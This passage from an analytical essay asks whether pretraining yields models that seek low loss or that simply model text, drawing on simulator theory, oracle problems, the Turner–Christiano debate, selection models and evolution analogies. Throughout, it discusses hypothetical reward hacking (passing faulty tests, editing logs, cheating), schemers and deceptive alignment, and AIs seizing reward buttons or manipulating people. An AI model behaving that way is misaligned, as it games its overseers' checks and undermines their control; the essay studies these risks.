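A model could also hold the goal of prediction in two ways. Its weights could encode the goal itself (*internal alignment*), or only a pointer to the goal, in which case the model uses its knowledge of the world to work out what the goal requires (*corrigible alignment*). For example, an internally aligned model might have a fixed idea of which websites it is predicting, while a corrigibly aligned one might aim to predict "whatever my developers collected" and use what it knows about AI companies to infer what that includes. The two would agree on ordinary text, but new information about how the developers collect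 data could change the corrigibly aligned model's predictions. A loss-seeking predictor could hold its goal in either way, so this distinction doesn't separate it from a data-modeling one.

### The model as a simulator

The fullest case for the data-modeling view is simulator theory, which alignment researchers have debated since 2022. According to this theory, pretraining pushes a model to match the probabilities with which real text continues, a target known as the simulation objective. Repeatedly drawing a token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text makes the text develop step by step, much as a physical system develops under the laws of physics. A chess player who wants to win obeys those laws, but winning is not a goal of the laws. In the same way, the model supplies the rule by which the text develops, and any goals belong to the characters in the text.

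One part of the theory is the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. In a story about a smuggler and a border guard, the same model predicts both, and it can predict that the smuggler's plan fails. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think the thesis is basically right. But the thesis doesn't favor data modeling over loss-seeking, because a loss-seeking predictor would have to predict the smuggler and the guard just as well. It does imply that we can't infer a model's goals from the characters it writes.

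The theory's claim about consequences is more relevant to loss-seeking. Reinforcement learning often scores a whole course of action by its result, so it can strengthen any step that leads to a good result, including gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Prediction loss scores each output by how well it matches the next token, and the output's later effects can't change that score. If a base model were an agent that valued accurate prediction, we might expect it to improve itself, resist shutdown, and make text more predictable when it could. Pretraining doesn't strengthen these behaviors, because none of them lowers the loss on a fixed document.

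This argument is about what training encourages. Simulator theory also assumes, as its proponents acknowledge, that the trained model ends up aligned with the simulation objective, so the theory can't be evidence that a model isn't loss-seeking.

Critics have questioned whether models simulate anything. Suppose a document gives a hash, which is a short code computed from a longer text, and then the text itself. The writer computed the hash from the text, but a predictor sees the hash first and would have to work backward to the text. That is practically impossible, and re-enacting what the writer did wouldn't help. Defenders reply that the theory describes how text develops when people sample from the model, and doesn't imply that the model re-enacts the writing process internally. That defense is reasonable, but it leaves open how the model computes its outputs, so a loss-seeking predictor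 could be a simulator in that sense.

Another objection was that training might still produce a model that accepts a higher loss on one token to make the next one easier to predict. In the extreme case, it might manipulate people into giving it resources for better predictions. The reply was that training encourages a model to do internal work now that will help with later tokens, but doesn't encourage it to choose outputs that steer the text, because its outputs never enter the training text. The reply came with two caveats. Training incentives don't strictly limit what a model will compute, and nobody can yet guarantee that a model has no preferences about the effects of its outputs.

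### Looking ahead within a document

People often call pretraining *myopic*, meaning that it encourages no concern for the future. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three meanings of the word. A myopic model could be one that never thinks about the future, cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction, or ignores the effects of its outputs. Pretraining encourages only the last, which the post calls *consequence-blindness*. It doesn't encourage the first, for example, because predicting the next move in a chess game can require thinking several moves ahead.

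Pretraining also rewards more than the next prediction, because of how most language models work. They are transformers, networks that compute a set of internal values, the hidden states, at each position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at each position read the hidden states from earlier positions. The loss on a later token therefore depends partly on earlier computation, and gradient descent adjusts that computation too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as

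$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

where θ_i stands for the weights as the network uses them at position *i*, and ℓ_j for the loss at position *j*. The terms with *j* greater than *i* push the computation at one position to help with predictions further on.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models do extra work for later tokens, which they call pre-caching, or whether the features most useful now also happen to be useful later, which they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis. They trained some transformers in the usual way and others with the forward-looking terms removed.

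The first experiment used an artificial task in which the model sometimes had to add up the sines of ten earlier numbers. The ordinary models learned to compute each sine as soon as they saw the number, although this didn't help with the current output. When the sum came up at 30% of positions, the ordinary model had a normalized loss of 0.003. The model trained without the forward-looking terms had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero.

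The effect was much smaller on real text. With the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ordinary training gave a loss of 3.28 nats and training without the forward-looking terms gave 3.40. A version that couldn't read any earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so computation that served only the current token provided about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more as models grew, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, that pointed the same way.

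*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also gives direct evidence that models prepare for particular words. It tested the Qwen-3 family of open models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters usually got "an" right. Hanna and Ameisen found features inside the larger model that represented "accountant" before it had written the article. When they switched such features off, the model got "an" wrong more often. When they strengthened such features in cases where a model had failed, it did much better.

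Larger Qwen-3 models often found a rhyme for the second line of a couplet but seldom planned the earlier words in the line to lead up to it. These models had some training after pretraining, so the results don't come from base models alone.

Planning ahead doesn't require loss-seeking. A network that picks "an" because "accountant" is coming is modeling the sentence. When a network gives up some accuracy on one token to gain more on later ones, gradient descent has made that trade by adjusting the weights, so the network doesn't need to represent the loss. Planning is also consistent with consequence-blindness, since in pretraining the document would have said "an accountant" whatever the network predicted.

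### Where the two predictors would part

Outside pretraining, a loss-seeking predictor might care about more than one prediction at a time. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein, 2023) points out that many policies for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, would get the lowest loss on historical data. One oracle might want the highest total accuracy over all the predictions it will ever make, so it would want as many easy questions as possible. Another might want the lowest total inaccuracy, so it would want few questions, because every new one can only add to the total. Either might give a poor answer now to influence what people ask next, while a data-modeling predictor that treats each question separately would have no reason to.

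The two predictors could also behave differently when a prediction affects what it predicts. If investors trust an oracle that says stock prices will rise, they buy shares and prices do rise. If it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein ask how an oracle would choose between two such self-confirming predictions. Suppose that reporting an 80% chance of outcome A makes the chance 80%, and reporting a 30% chance makes it 30%. Both reports are honest, but the expected loss is 0.500 nats for the first and 0.611 for the second, so a loss-seeking predictor would report 80%. An honest reporter has no preference between them, so something else about its computation would determine which one it gives.

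A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest reporting minimizes expected loss for a given set of probabilities, but here the report changes the probabilities, so the rule no longer makes the two predictors agree. A loss-seeking predictor would favor whichever outcome was easier to predict. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider this dangerous because dead people are easier to predict than living ones, and a highly predictable world need not be a good one.

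A data-modeling predictor isn't guaranteed to behave well in this situation either. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out that historical data contain no case in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, or should have affected it but didn't. Training therefore doesn't teach a model whether to take its own influence into account. A predictor that forecasts a world in which people act on its prediction would have had the same training loss as one that forecasts a world in which it never made the prediction.

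Developers could settle this by changing the training data. One proposal is to hide a random fraction of the oracle's predictions until the outcomes are known, and update the model only on the hidden ones. The oracle would then learn to predict as if nobody would see its answer. Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein think this could still fail, because people might ask the same question again in different words and act on the answer they do see. The oracle would then have influenced the outcome that the hidden prediction was about.

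Ordinary pretraining also departs from the simple case when the training text includes language model output. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that the assumption of consequence-blindness then partly breaks down, because the text is no longer independent of how such models behave. A model predicting text by a system much like itself could face several self-consistent answers, as the stock market oracle does. But each document is fixed by the time the model trains on it, so the model can't lower its loss on that document by changing the text it generates. That text can influence later training data, which would matter to a model that aimed to lower the loss of its successors or its own future versions.

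The two predictors might also differ on prompts where the training set doesn't match the world. Suppose the training data end in 2022 and a prompt begins with a news article dated 2050. Any such article in the training set must be fiction or have the wrong date, so a loss-seeking predictor that assumes it is in training would continue the article as fiction. A data-modeling predictor that models the content of certain websites at any date, including future dates, might instead try to forecast the real news of 2050.

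Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues tried something like this with models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. One model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The pattern was irregular, though, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. The researchers consider the evidence weak, but their best guess is that current models mostly don't make real predictions about the future.

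Even a clear result would not have revealed loss-seeking, because a data-modeling predictor whose data ends in 2022 would also treat the article as fiction. Such a prompt can show what process a model is predicting, but not whether the model is trying to lower its loss. The "Lyon" example is a better test because predicting the document and minimizing the loss lead to different answers there.

### Which loss would it seek?

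It is also unclear exactly what goal a loss-seeking predictor would have. In 2021, researchers debated whether GPT-3's base objective was to predict the next word of any text, of typical internet text from 2019, of a random sample from the dataset OpenAI had collected, or of only the part of that dataset used in training.

Some argued that a text outside the training data has no loss, because no program ever scored the model on it. One can only ask what its loss would have been if the developers had trained the model on it.

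All the versions of the objective agree on the training text but could lead to very different behavior elsewhere. A model that wanted to predict any text well would try to forecast the article from 2050, while a model that wanted to do well on OpenAI's dataset would treat it as fiction. One participant in the debate argued that this made the problem more serious. People who expect a model to want what developers trained it for should say which version they mean and explain why the model couldn't have ended up with another.

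The distinction between data modeling and loss-seeking also becomes less sharp. If "low loss" only means predicting the text that OpenAI collected, a loss-seeking model behaves much like a data-modeling predictor with that dataset as its camera. The two still differ if the loss-seeking model aims for the score itself, for example by answering "Lyon" or preferring the more predictable of two self-confirming outcomes.

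### What decides between them

Both predictors get the same loss on ordinary training data, so the data can't be used to distinguish the two hypotheses. Which predictor training produces therefore depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network's design and of gradient descent to favor one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

One such tendency may be a preference for simpler computations. Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein think this favors honest reporting, because the honest report already scores best under a proper scoring rule, so searching for the best-scoring report adds computation without changing the result. This is a good reason to expect data modeling, though not a conclusive one. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that a model that already understood the world could encode the goal of low loss with very little added complexity, so leaving the goal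 out might not make the model much simpler. They think most of the difference in complexity comes from the camera, and that the simplest camera might belong to a general inductor instead of the physical predictor they hope for.

The order in which a network learns things might also matter. If the result of training depends heavily on the path it takes, a network that learns to model text long before it understands its own training could continue only modeling text, because nothing in the loss would push it to change. If training tends to reach the same solution by any path, the simplicity of the final computation would matter more than what the network learned first.

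## Why might a model that understands its training come to aim at low loss?

The loss on ordinary text doesn't favor a predictor that aims at low loss, so people who expect one usually argue that aiming at low loss is a more general strategy. A model that understands how developers train it can apply one rule, "give the output that would score best", in every context, including those where its more specific habits fail. Training might then strengthen that rule more than any of the habits. Researchers developed this argument for reinforcement learning, and parts of it don't carry over to pretraining.

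### One rule for every context

A capable base model has learned from its training text how developers train language models, including how graders score outputs in reinforcement learning. If the model can also tell that these facts apply to itself, it has *situational awareness*, meaning it knows that it is a model and how people train, test and use it.

Suppose developers now train this model by reinforcement learning on thousands of kinds of task. It develops habits for each kind, such as reading the error message before fixing a bug. When it then has to write a database query, its bug-fixing habits help little. It considers how the grader will check the query, predicts that the grader will time it, and writes a faster query. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the query, including the reasoning about the grader. That reasoning can be reinforced on every kind of task, while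 a bug-fixing habit is reinforced only on bugs. After enough tasks, reasoning about the grader could influence the model's behavior more than any single habit does.

Turner accepts part of this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks may strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each task-specific skill is strengthened only by its own task. But, as Turner points out, training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

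The argument works only if the model thinks about the grader at least occasionally and doing so raises its reward on average. Strengthening this habit in one task must also strengthen it in others. If being rewarded for thinking about graders during database work made the model no more likely to think about them when summarizing an article, the result would be just another narrow habit.

### Christiano's objection to Turner

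Paul Christiano made the best-known version of the argument in a 2022 comment on Turner's essay. Christiano agreed that nobody can fully describe a trained policy as optimizing any one thing, but argued that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to do better than a policy like "try to complete the task". Gradient descent should therefore favor the first policy over time. Christiano added that the same conclusion holds for small fragments of policies.

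For example, suppose four out of 100 coding tasks have faulty tests that accept only a wrong answer. A model that tries to write correct code passes 96, while one that works out what the tests accept passes all 100.

Turner replied that Christiano's description fits the simplest methods, which adjust the policy directly toward higher reward, but not methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn to estimate the value of each action. Turner also thought that many complications could keep gradient descent from reaching the policy with the highest possible reward. For example, an agent that can predict how an experience would change it might pass up a very rewarding blueberry to avoid coming to care only about blueberries.

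Jacob Cannell, another commenter, found this combination of abilities odd. He argued that an agent that can predict the effects of its own training updates can surely also predict reward, and that without some other consideration it would go for the blueberry. Turner answered that people recognized vices as self-reinforcing habits long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain, so a crude idea of how one's values drift could be enough. Cannell is right that foresight alone doesn't protect an agent from reward-seeking, because the agent must also have values it prefers to keep.

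### What the agent never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent has tried. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes agreed with Turner that developers won't build agents that try everything, and added that an agent that already likes completing tasks might avoid experiences that would teach it to like reward.

Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration could explain why an agent would learn "task completion" instead of "reward". The explanation would require the reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano called "an extremely strong condition". Richard Ngo sided with Byrnes. Ngo wondered whether Christiano was thinking only of optimal policies, since even an agent that doesn't deliberately avoid anything could learn some other goal before training converges.

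Lukas Finnveden distinguished two kinds of mismatch between reward and task. In the first, they agree almost perfectly except in a few extreme situations, such as when the AI seizes control of its own reward. Byrnes's explanation is plausible there, because the agent can go through all of training without meeting the exception. In the second, small mismatches are everywhere. An AI that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like best, so it can't avoid discovering this. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that regularization (extra terms that push training toward simpler solutions) could still favor a policy that earns slightly less reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point about exploration, arguing that reward can only evaluate motivations that a model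 has tried out.

Under Finnveden's distinction, pretraining differs from training on human ratings. Cross-entropy scores honest estimates best, so pretraining lacks the small, constant mismatches that make Christiano's objection strong for human feedback. Its remaining mismatches are rare faults in the scoring program, which are closer to Finnveden's first kind.

### The behavioral selection model

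Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turned these arguments into a general method. They define cognitive patterns as computations inside a model that influence its actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if it changes the model's actions substantially and in many contexts. They argue that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. They call a pattern a motivation, or an "X-seeker", if it favors whatever actions it believes will lead to X. The term describes how the model behaves and doesn't imply that anything inside it resembles a desire.

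Applying the principle means tracing how a model's actions affect its later influence. Mallen and Shlegeris use the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another network. An agent that wants only to pass the correct tests misses some reward whenever a test is wrong. An agent that wants reward collects all of it. An agent with a distant goal can also collect all of it, if it pursues reward so that it will still exist after training. An agent with a separate narrow motive for each source of reward can do the same. The last three agents could behave identically in training but very differently afterward.

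What an agent wants can also differ slightly from what strengthens that desire. If an agent wants the log files to contain a high reward number and achieves this by passing tests, training strengthens the desire. If it edits the log files instead, training doesn't strengthen the desire, because the log files don't affect the weights. The same would be true of a model that wanted the stored value of its loss to be low.

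Mallen and Shlegeris expect narrow motives to weaken relative to more general ones as tasks become more varied. Whenever the model has no narrow motive suited to a task but knows what would score well, training strengthens a more general motive. They compare this to training a language model on text, where each update strengthens both the model's memory of a particular text and any general knowledge that would have helped to predict it. Later texts strengthen the general knowledge again but not the memory, so larger models rely increasingly on general patterns. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one narrow motive for each could be enough.

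Training can strengthen several motives equally well, so selection only partly explains which one a model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call the other factors that make a motive more or less likely "implicit priors." Training may favor a general motive because a network can store it in fewer weights than a long list of special cases. Speed may instead favor habits, which don't require the model to first work out what the grader wants. Schemers, which seek influence as a means to some other long-term goal, are more likely because so many such goals are possible. Finally, models after reinforcement learning still behave much as they did after pretraining, partly because they never try many of the tricks that would have earned more reward. For this reason, Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect even very capable AIs to have the motives that training rewards most.

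Proponents of the model have since acknowledged some large omissions. It doesn't cover what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which could matter more than selection. It also leaves out culture, which shapes much of what people want and might shape AIs that keep memories and exchange messages. Neither omission matters much for pretraining, when an AI can't deliberate at length or talk to other AIs.

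### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this kind of selection as an equation. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in an output, and let *ω* be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that output. If the trait is visible in the output itself, the average level *T* of the trait changes by

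$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are polite. If a training step multiplies the probability of the polite answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8, the share of polite answers rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase of 0.1 equals the covariance between politeness and the multiplier. The reward may have had nothing to do with politeness, perhaps because the polite answers just happened to be correct more often.

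Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion on a fixed set of test questions. Training had strengthened the rule "follow the suggestion", which applies to every question and needs no arithmetic. This is good evidence that training can favor a general shortcut over a skill, but it isn't evidence of reward-seeking, because the models may have followed suggestions without any thought of reward.

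The equation also implies that a trait that never appears in any output can't spread by this kind of selection. It could still change as a side effect, since an update can alter how a model computes an output it would have given anyway. Soubki and colleagues include a second term for that in the full equation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Before such frameworks, most discussion relied on qualitative arguments.

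### How many tasks would it take?

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to work out when reward-seeking would take over. (Researchers have looked for it in real models with mixed results: *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that it grew during a training run of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.) In the mathematical model, an AI attempts a task in one of two ways. With probability *p* it reasons about how to get reward, and it then earns an average reward of *s*, its reward-seeking skill. Otherwise it relies on what it has learned about that type of task and earns *ℓ*, its local skill. Its expected reward is

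$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so each can be written as the sigmoid function of an underlying number, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Let *p* = σ(z), *s* = σ(x) and *ℓ* = σ(y). If training moves each number in the direction that raises the expected reward, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \beta\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

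where α and β measure how easily the AI learns each skill. The tendency to reason about reward grows only while reward-seeking earns more than the local skill. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it, so a rarely used reward-seeking skill improves slowly while the local skill catches up. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large enough advantage, or if the AI learns it so quickly that it soon overtakes the local skill.

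Variety matters because practice on one task can carry over to another. Suppose there are *N* similar tasks, and a fraction τ of every increase in the tendency to reason about reward carries over to each of the others. The tendency then grows *K* = 1 + (N − 1)τ times as fast. If local skills don't carry over at all, they improve no faster than before. While *p* is small, its growth is approximately

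$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx K\,p^2\,(s-\ell)$$

Integrating this from the starting value *p*₀ shows that *p* rises sharply only if *K* × *A* is at least about 1/*p*₀, where *A* is the advantage of reward-seeking summed over time until the local skill catches up. For example, suppose the reward-seeking skill stays at 0.6, the local skill starts at 0.4 with β = 1, and τ is 0.5. Then *A* is about 0.33. Reward-seeking takes over at roughly 600 tasks if the AI starts by reasoning about reward in 1% of its attempts, and at roughly 6,000 if it starts at 0.1%.

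This threshold is the critical diversity. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the critical diversity is about ten times higher, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a nearly straight line. *Physics of RL* reports such a line, and simulations in which the tasks differed from one another gave the same kind of scaling. Making reward-seeking rare at the start therefore only postpones the problem if developers keep adding new kinds of task.

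The model depends on assumptions that might not hold. It treats the two skills as independent, although a coder who is good at guessing what tests check probably also needs to be good at coding. *Physics of RL* notes that if local skill also improved the reward-seeking skill, training would select reward-seeking more easily. But one reader objected that if reward-seeking only builds on local skill, it adds overhead without a benefit, and training should simply improve the local skill. The reader also pointed out that generality doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from other abilities, since arithmetic is useful in many tasks too.

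### The same equations in pretraining

The model in *Physics of RL* concerns reinforcement learning, but the earlier mixture of an ordinary predictor and a scoring computation gives almost the same equation for pretraining. As before, the ordinary predictor gives the true token a probability of *a*, the scoring computation gives it *b*, and the scoring computation has a share *w* of the output. Let the mixed probability be *P*, and let *w* = σ(z). Gradient descent on the loss then gives

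$$\frac{dz}{dt} = w(1-w)\,\frac{b-a}{P}$$

The gap *b* − *a* takes the place of *s* − *ℓ*. If both computations have the same knowledge, they give the same output on ordinary text, so *a* equals *b* and the gap is zero. More varied text increases *K*, but *K* multiplies the gap, so the product is still zero. On this account, loss-seeking gains no advantage from the diversity of pretraining text, even though that text is far more diverse than any set of reinforcement learning tasks.

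In reinforcement learning, aiming at what the grader will accept can be more general than any habit for a particular task. In pretraining, the task of predicting the next text is already the same for every document, so a model doesn't need to think about its loss to have a rule for an unfamiliar one. The shift in language models from memorized text to general knowledge supports this, because the knowledge that replaced memory was of grammar, facts and writers, which are all features of the text.

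With equal scores, what a network learns first could decide the outcome. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), by a group that studies how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, examines this situation. The strength θᵢ of each behavior *i* changes according to

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where πᵢ is the probability of the behavior, rᵢ its reward, and r̄ the average reward. Two equally good behaviors have the same advantage over the average, but the more common one gets the larger update. Geodesic proved that the ratio between them keeps growing as long as the AI still has some worse behavior to give up.

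The loss of a mixture behaves the same way, with rᵢ − r̄ replaced by (bᵢ − P)/P. Suppose 90% of a network's output early in pretraining comes from crude habits that give the true token a probability of 0.1. Another 9% comes from modeling the text and 1% from reasoning about the score, both of which give the true token a probability of 0.8. *P* is then 0.17, and the update is about 0.33 for modeling the text and 0.04 for reasoning about the score. As the crude habits disappear, both updates shrink toward zero, and modeling the text keeps the larger share of the output. A network learns about ordinary text well before it can represent its own training, so the real ratio of text modeling to score reasoning would probably be much greater than nine to one.

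Geodesic also simulated a less reassuring case. An AI could do a task honestly for an average reward of 0.8 or cheat for a reward of 1. If cheating was rare at first, the AI learned to do the task honestly, but with enough further training it switched to cheating. An early lead therefore delays a better-scoring behavior but doesn't prevent it. Faults in how pretraining scores predictions might give loss-seeking a similar small advantage over data modeling, and pretraining runs are long. Whether loss-seeking would ever overtake data modeling depends on how common the faults are and whether the model could handle them with narrow habits, which would remove the advantage.

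### What a base model gains from knowing about itself

So far the two predictors have had the same knowledge. A model that knows about its own training might also know things that improve its predictions, and researchers disagree about how much this helps during pretraining.

Some argue that knowing how it fits into the world barely helps a model predict the next token, because most text is about other things. A model can predict the next line of a recipe or a court judgment without knowing that it is a model. An agent in reinforcement learning, by contrast, acts in the world and often does better if it knows what it is and what it can do. If self-knowledge saved a model one nat on one token in every 100,000, it would lower the average loss by 0.00001 nats, while models the size of GPT-2 have losses of around 3 nats.

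Critics reply that the gain should increase as developers filter their data more heavily, for example by removing repeated text (deduplication). Suppose a news agency's story appears on many websites, and 70% of the web pages that open with its first paragraph continue with its second. After developers remove most of the copies, only 5% of the remaining pages with that opening continue with the second paragraph. A model that predicts the web in general gives the second paragraph a probability of 0.7, so its expected loss on whether the page continues that way is about 1.16 nats. A model that takes the filtering into account gives it a probability of 0.05, and its expected loss is about 0.20 nats.

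A model could also use knowledge of its own structure to predict text by or about AI, such as what other language models write or what a machine learning paper will report. It could better predict an AI company's decisions if it understood how the company's systems work. If its own earlier outputs were in the training data, it could predict them by knowing how it tends to answer. These cases should become more common as language models write more of the text on the internet.

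Both sides accept that self-knowledge has some value in pretraining, but defenders of the first view say it matters less there than in almost any reinforcement learning setup. They add that deceptive alignment depends heavily on when a model gains this knowledge, because a model can't play along with its training before it knows it is being trained.

The critics are right that the gain is more than zero, and a large enough network may learn things that help on only a few tokens. But every item on the list improves the model's account of where the text came from. A model that predicts deduplicated data is still predicting what comes next in that collection, just as a model that predicts security camera footage has to allow for the lens. A network could also learn much of this without any concept of itself, for example by learning to assign low probability to a full repeat of a passage it has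 memorized.

Self-knowledge takes a model from having the concept of a loss to believing that a loss applies to it, which the convergence argument requires. There is a reason for pretraining to produce this belief, but no comparable reason for it to make the belief determine the model's output.

### Thinking about the loss in a single pass

Reasoning about the score also takes up a larger share of a model's computation in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a few sentences about the grader add little to its length. In pretraining, the next token always comes from the document, so the model has nowhere to write its own thoughts. Any reasoning about the loss has to fit within the fixed number of layers used to predict each token, which leaves less capacity for other computation.

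Reasoning about the loss could take little computation, because a network wouldn't need to derive the properties of cross-entropy for every word. It could work out early in a document that a program is scoring its predictions, and later positions could read that conclusion through attention. It might even store the conclusion permanently in its weights. But on ordinary text this reasoning always leads to "give your honest probabilities", and a network that has stored only that result, without the reasoning, is a data-modeling predictor.

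Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar process in reinforcement learning. If a schemer never has to do anything in training except get reward, it may lose the part of itself that would have acted on its other goal, because that part is never used. A loss-seeking predictor could likewise stop aiming at low loss during pretraining. If the scoring program never had a fault, the part that would have answered "Lyon" in response to one would never act, and the usual penalty on large weights would slowly erase it.

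### Does a predictor have anything to protect?

Turner's trash-collecting AI avoids the reward button because it already has values to protect. A data-modeling predictor has no such values. The characters in its text may have goals, but the computation that predicts them doesn't share those goals, so it would have no reason to resist if gradient descent started to make it seek low loss. Turner's defense is therefore missing in pretraining. Anyone who expects base models not to seek low loss has to rely on the zero gap in loss, the fact that data modeling develops first, and the extra computation that reasoning about loss would require.

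If a base model somehow acquired a goal, protecting that goal would give it a reason to seek low loss. Commenting on Turner's example, Quintin Pope said an AI would probably want control of the reward button, if only to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A model in pretraining has no button, so it could protect its goal only by predicting well, like the deceptive agent described earlier. This would only partly work, because no model can predict real text perfectly and every error changes the weights a little.

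## Did evolution produce creatures that want fitness?

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when organisms with it leave more descendants than others. It shaped humans over a very long time, yet few people seem to arrange their lives around spreading their genes. Both sides in the debate about AI motives use this observation, comparing natural selection to gradient descent and fitness to a good training score. The comparison's value as evidence depends partly on whether people really don't pursue fitness.

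### Counting copies of a gene

The simplest measure of fitness is the number of offspring an organism leaves in the next generation. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* illustrates this with peppered moths. If 1% of the light moths' offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, the fitness of light moths is 0.01 × 300 = 3. If a gene variant for dark wings hides moths better in a sooty city and raises their survival to 1.33%, dark moths have a fitness of about 4. If the two kinds start out equally common, dark moths make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations.

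*Inclusive genetic fitness* also counts the copies of a gene that spread through relatives. Suppose a bird can either raise two chicks of her own or spend the season feeding her sister's brood, which would let the sister raise five more chicks than she could alone. Take one rare gene variant that the bird carries. Each of her own chicks has a 1/2 chance of inheriting it. Her sister has a 1/2 chance of carrying it too and would pass it to half of her chicks, so each niece or nephew has a 1/4 chance. The expected numbers of copies are

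$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \ \text{(own chicks)}, \qquad 5 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1.25 \ \text{(sister's extra chicks)}$$

A variant that makes birds more likely to help in this situation would therefore spread, although the helper raises no chicks herself. If her help added only three chicks, the expected number would be 0.75 and the variant would become rarer. The general condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the relatedness (1/2 for full sisters), *B* is the relative's extra offspring and *C* is the offspring that the helper gives up. With five extra chicks, *rB* is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 she gives up.

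The bird doesn't do this arithmetic. An urge to feed any chick in the nest where she grew up could be enough, because those chicks are usually her relatives. Selection would favor the urge because it helps spread the gene behind it, but the bird would simply want to feed chicks.

### One fact, two arguments

The usual account of humans is similar. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, presents humans as a "famous example" of a trained system whose objective differs from the one used in training. People act out of pleasure, love and curiosity, which led to many offspring in the environment where humans evolved. Today people use contraception, and the taste for sweet food that once helped them find scarce nutrition makes them overweight. The textbook adds that the same mismatch could arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word.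 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the point about people much earlier in *Thou Art Godshatter*. He noted that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century, and that the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it can lead to children.

In Turner's essay, humans are the counterexample to the inference from "selected for X" to "optimizes X". Turner added that this inference would be too weak even if the rest of the essay were wrong and reinforcement learning did produce agents that optimize for reward.

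In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, use the human case to forecast how AI will behave. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares summed up the forecast as "You don't get what you train for." AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that people who enjoyed sugar got more energy and were more likely to survive, so selection produced a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for calories. Once people controlled their food supply, they made sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from an AI trained to win human approval. If it gained more power than it had in training, it might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue some stranger aim that nobody chose.

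Some of the book's examples support this less well than others. The peacock's tail can increase reproduction by attracting mates, even though it makes the bird easier for predators to see, and *Thirteen Misunderstandings About Natural Selection*, by Al-Shawaf, Zreik and Buss, calls reproduction the "bottom line". The tail shows that the products of selection are hard to predict, which is part of the book's case, but not that they depart from fitness. Sucralose is also a doubtful example. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that obesity harms health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories brings people closer to what selection favored. Contraception is a better example because it directly prevents reproduction.

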